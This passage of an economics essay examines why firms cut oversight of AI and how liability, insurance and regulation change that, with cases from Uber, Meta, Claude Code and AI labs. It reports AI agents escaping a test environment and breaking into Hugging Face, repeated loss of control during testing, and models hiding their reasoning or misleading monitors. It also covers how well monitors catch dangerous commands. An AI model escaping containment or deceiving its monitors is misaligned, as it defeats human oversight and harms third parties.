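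Another limit is that firms can't pay more than they have. Suppose a start-up has $5 million, and its AI agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. Monitoring would prevent this for $20,000 a year, which is worth buying overall because the average loss is $50,000 a year. But the start-up can lose at most $5 million, so its own average loss is $5,000 a year, less than the monitoring costs. Lawyers call firms that can't pay the damages they owe "judgment-proof".

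### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will show how well liability works when the harm is easy to trace. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

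In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that California calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

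A court can make a firm give up what it gained by skipping checks, rather than pay for the damage, so the court doesn't have to estimate everyone's losses. But this remedy is too weak by itself if firms often escape detection. A firm that gains $12 by skipping a check and has to return it one time in four still keeps $9 on average. To cancel the gain, it would have to pay $48 when caught.

The Hugging Face break-in was unusually easy to trace because the victim was another technology company and OpenAI disclosed it. The other incidents in the case may be harder to trace. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. A regulator can't punish incidents it doesn't know about, and a company that expects a lawsuit has less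 reason to report them.

Bonta also has to show that OpenAI should have expected the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security. An earlier suit by Florida is broader, claiming both negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so a court has to decide how much checking was enough. A firm that is strictly liable pays for the harm even if it was careful, and can judge for itself which checks are worth their cost.

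The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability could make managers more careful even at firms that can't pay for the damage they cause, although few managers could pay for a large disaster either.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a firm more or less careful. If the insurer pays for every error and charges the same premium whether or not the firm checks, $\phi$ falls towards zero and the firm has no reason to check. A lower premium for firms that check rewards them for being careful.

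Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the loss of caution that comes with being insured. Insurers can make the client pay part of each claim, monitor its conduct, or refuse cover unless it follows certain practices. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer, but the paper also covers cases in which insurers underpriced risks to gain customers or encouraged box-ticking.

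Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of firms that can't pay. If the start-up in the earlier example had to buy $50 million of cover, its premium would be at least $50,000 a year without monitoring and could be much lower with it, so the start-up would gain by spending $20,000 on monitoring. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the monitoring worked, the premium would be the same either way and the start-up would skip the monitoring. It would have even less reason to be careful than before, because its own $5 million would no longer be at stake.

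Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few major AI developers, through a specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly. A developer could not be the sole owner of its insurer, since it would then be insuring itself. Catalini and colleagues also favour compulsory insurance, but warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the most widespread damage from very capable AI. They want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what AI agents did, so that insurers have data for setting prices.

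Ordinary business insurance increasingly excludes AI. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

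Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over the new exclusions.

An insurance exclusion for AI makes a solvent firm bear more of its own losses, which should encourage it to check the AI's work. But this works only if the firm knows about the exclusion, and Lucas reports that most clients haven't reviewed their cover. They may keep skipping checks because they believe an insurer will pay. An exclusion also means that no insurer inspects the firm's checks or offers a discount for them, and people harmed by a small firm may get nothing.

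Some new insurers are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor all of a client's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. It would have a direct reason to check that its monitoring works, because it would pay for any harm it missed. But $10 million wouldn't cover much if many clients used the same AI model and it failed for all of them at once.

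### Rules that bind every competitor

If a rule requires all firms to make the same checks, no firm can win customers by skipping them. This removes $g$ from the inequality, and a fine for breaking the rule adds to the cost of skipping. Both firms in the race example would welcome the rule, since each would earn 40 instead of 35. They would oppose it if accidents cost them less than 10, however much the accidents cost everyone else.

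*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a common rule with restraint by a single company. In the paper, three leading AI labs each decide how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning the market but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms top human experts. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit disappears.

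These figures are illustrations. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and sets the strength of competition to produce that choice, so it is unsurprising that competition explains most of their speed. The 75% chance of catastrophe in the main example comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. The point about one lab's restraint is more convincing because it follows from the rivals' incentives.

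A common rule also works better if it limits how fast the labs develop AI. In September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's main example, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while coordinating their speed lowers it to 4%.

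*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and specialists that adapt it, and concludes that a low minimum standard can reduce safety, possibly because the developer, which moves first, leaves safety work to specialists who will have to do it anyway. Tsoy does not find this effect in a model with several competing firms. In that model, minimum standards raise spending on safety, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

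Foreign rivals are a harder problem. A country can apply its rule to everything sold there, as the EU does with the AI Act, but its own firms may still lose business abroad. Governments may also fear falling behind. Catalini and colleagues model a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10. If one slows to 8 for safety, its security falls from 0 to −2. If both slow to 8, both stay at 0. So neither would lose security under a joint agreement, but neither wants to go first, and each needs a way to confirm that the other has slowed.

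### Public money for cheaper checks

Governments can also lower $k$ by paying for tools that make checking quicker. Suppose a public database supplied the links that cut the check on the analyst's brief from 28 minutes to 13. The check would then cost $13 and save the firm an average of $16. The firm would check without any new law or lawsuit, unless skipping the check brought in more than $3 of extra business per brief.

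Firms tend to underinvest in tools for checking AI because others benefit from them. A firm that discovers a new kind of AI error pays for the discovery, but if it publishes the result, its competitors can use it for free. If it keeps the result secret, its competitors may have to find the same error themselves. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for certified data, shared records of failures and independent testers. Foreign rivals are less of a problem with this approach, because cheaper checking doesn't force a firm to raise its prices.

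The tools still need upkeep as AI models change, and they won't help much with errors that nobody has thought to look for. Public test cases can also lose their value if developers train their models on them.

Cheaper checks have the least effect where the firm bears almost none of the loss. If it bears 1%, a check on the brief saves it only $1.60 on average, so it would skip any check that took longer than 96 seconds. Public tools are unlikely to make checking that quick, so where harm is rarely traced to the firm, someone else would have to pay for the check or the law would have to require it.

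## Have firms cut oversight to save money?

Skipping checks can be profitable when other people bear most of the damage, but that doesn't prove firms skip them for this reason. Murray writes that companies often ship AI-written code that nobody could realistically audit in full, but doesn't name any of these companies. Before blaming cost for a particular cut, we need to know what oversight the firm removed and why. What happened afterwards also matters, because some checks catch so little that a firm is right to drop them.

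### Uber's second operator

In September and October 2017, Uber went from two employees to one in each self-driving car it tested on public roads. Previously, one employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and labelled unusual events. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, says Uber combined the jobs because using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars, and because a new tablet had made the labelling simple enough for one person to do both.

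On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking down towards a phone until about a second before the collision. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also found that Uber supervised its operators badly and made this worse by removing the second operator, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine.

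The second operator might have missed the pedestrian too, since the job mostly involved a laptop. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a driver looking at a phone, and the tablet that took over the second operator's official job didn't replace that check. Uber's managers could watch video from a driver-facing camera, but they usually did so only after someone reported a problem. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that they had ever looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

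Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radar signals interfered with each other. After the crash, Uber's engineers fixed this by changing the frequency of their radar. Because Uber had a technical reason, this is weaker evidence of cost-cutting than the removal of the second operator.

Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, every car had two operators again, and the one in the passenger seat now had to watch the road as well. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

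Running more cars with the same staff saves money, so cost is the best explanation for this cut. It is harder to say whether the cut was a mistake on Uber's own terms. Suppose Uber had 100 operators, enough for 50 cars with two in each or 100 cars with one. Over about five months, the change would have added at most 250 car-months of testing. The nine-month halt then lost Uber 450 car-months, even if it would have run only 50 cars. But nobody knew in 2017 that there would be a crash. If managers had put the chance at one in ten, the expected loss would have been 45 car-months, against a gain of 250. If the pedestrian's life is left out of the calculation, the cut looks well worth making on those numbers.

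### Meta's risk reviews

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, people had done nearly all of these reviews. They considered whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false content, and product teams couldn't launch it without their approval. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team then confirms that it has met them. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

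The main motive seems to have been speed. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decision-making. Allyn and Bond link the change to a long effort to move faster than competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. It is unclear whether Meta also wanted to save on reviewers' wages, but launching sooner is also worth money.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex ones, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This would be ordinary selective review, and it could improve oversight if reviewers spent the time saved on harder cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with people checking it. But the documents also show that Meta was considering automating decisions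 about AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which do not sound low-risk.

The AI also works from answers given by a team that wants to launch, so a risk the team overlooks may never reach a reviewer. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

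Allyn and Bond report no harm from the change, but it had been under way for only about two months, and they give no results from Meta's audits. It is therefore unclear whether Meta found a cheaper check or is checking less. If the new reviews miss more, users will bear most of the damage. Users in the European Union may be partly protected, because Meta's Irish headquarters keeps control of decisions about them and EU law requires stricter policing of platforms. This is consistent with legal penalties making a firm keep checks that it drops elsewhere.

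### How often do people approve an agent's actions without reading them?

Individual users cut oversight too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Nearly half of command-line users had also written standing permissions, many broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

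A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also tried the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones:

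| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, and testers would still have had to answer every request. Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

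Testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so they were probably less careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and the results might differ for subtler ones. People may do better when an agent asks them less often and about more important things. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual actions, although that may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with.

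Anthropic also compared real sessions its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, so the gap isn't necessarily due to auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 12% of simulated attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

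Anthropic has an interest in these results, since it sells the product and says that business customers who adopted auto mode merge about 25% more pull requests. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a fair amount of bias to erase. For routine actions, auto mode probably costs less and catches more errors. For high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

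Users who turned the requests off without putting anything in their place were checking less. Anthropic's figures don't include their reasons, but the obvious one is to avoid interruptions. Some may have been working in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't do much damage. Outside a sandbox, the developer saves time, but an employer or its customers may bear the loss if something goes wrong. Users who would have approved nearly everything anyway gave up little protection.

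### Monitoring inside AI companies

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models acting on aims that people didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

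Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. The review doesn't show that the monitoring was weak because of cost, or that it had been cut at all, since it may never have been stronger.

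Anthropic's risk report also disclosed a lapse in a different safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. That suggests the lapse was a mistake rather than an attempt to save money.

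*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources say that these models are hard to contain in tests and that some have hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Employees who understand what a release would mean fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

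This is a fear about what executives will do, and it doesn't show that either company weakened its oversight to cut costs. Mills also describes a more basic problem. Researchers haven't found a way to control the most advanced models, so a larger budget for oversight might not be enough. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

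A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) says that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. This explains why companies develop AI quickly, but it isn't evidence that they dropped any particular check.

Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected to the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He said it had dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

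Amodei also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. On that view, pausing while competitors continued would lose Anthropic influence as well as revenue, so competition is a plausible reason for dropping the promise. However, the change affects what Anthropic has to do when it finds a problem, not how much effort it puts into looking for one. It also doesn't prove that Anthropic has since continued work that the old policy would have required it to stop.

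### Firms that added oversight or held back

Like Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic added checks after an accident. After their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both also reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to improve safety. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) traces a broader change in the companies' thinking to the break-in at Hugging Face.

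OpenAI also delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it introduced new safety practices at the same time. The delay seems to have been short, since it was in the news by 10 August and OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would soon release Astra broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get Astra's strongest hacking abilities at first. Like selective review, restricting only those abilities concentrates precautions where the risk is greatest, so it probably cost OpenAI less than holding back the whole model for longer.

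On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It also had no plans to release a stronger model, known as Model 2. That may not be a sign of restraint, since the company describes it as standard practice for experimental models in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work.

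Anthropic has better examples of putting safety ahead of revenue. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists several such decisions from the past year, including strict filters on biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. A spokesperson also told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list cost the company a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

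The biology filters are probably the best evidence that a firm will pay for oversight that mainly protects other people. The filters presumably block some harmless questions from paying customers, and most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to Anthropic. The eleven-month gap shows that a company can accept that drawback and still fail to run the safeguard everywhere.

A firm that keeps its oversight may also lose business to one that cuts it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. The dispute was about what the military could use AI for rather than how to check its output, but it shows how quickly a competitor can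 take over the work.

Most of these additions fit the idea that firms choose oversight based on what it costs them. The crash stopped all of Uber's testing, and a second operator was cheap compared with that. OpenAI delayed Astra before any harm from its release, but after the Hugging Face break-in and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another accident could have cost it far more than a few weeks' delay. The biology filters fit this explanation less well, although Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid regulation or lawsuits.

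### How strong is the evidence that cost drives cuts?

There is good evidence that Uber cut oversight to save money, and fairly good evidence that Meta did, if saving time counts as saving money. Two companies are too few to show how common such cuts are, and they are a poor sample because of how cases become public. The details of Uber's decision became public because someone died and a federal agency investigated. Allyn and Bond obtained internal documents from Meta, and Anthropic published its approval figures to explain a change to its product.

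Suppose 100 firms each drop an oversight check, and each has a 2% chance of an accident that leads to an investigation. The public would hear of about two of the cuts, both of which ended badly. People might conclude that cuts are rare and dangerous, even though 100 firms made them and the other 98 cuts might have been harmless or caused damage that nobody traced. Firms that add checks have good reason to announce it, so restored oversight is probably overrepresented in public reports.

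Oversight can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it, which leaves no decision to leak. At the software company where engineers had to double their output, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, so each change got less attention without anyone having to abolish review. Outsiders are unlikely to notice this, given that Anthropic took most of a year to notice that some of its own filters weren't running.

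The claim that cost regularly drives cuts in oversight therefore still depends more on what we know about firms' incentives than on documented cases. If firms reported their reviewers' hours, the amount of AI work they reviewed and the errors found later, outsiders could check whether review time per item was falling and whether more errors were escaping as a result. AI developers are a long way from this kind of reporting. Cotra points out that they don't normally make standardised safety claims that others could check.
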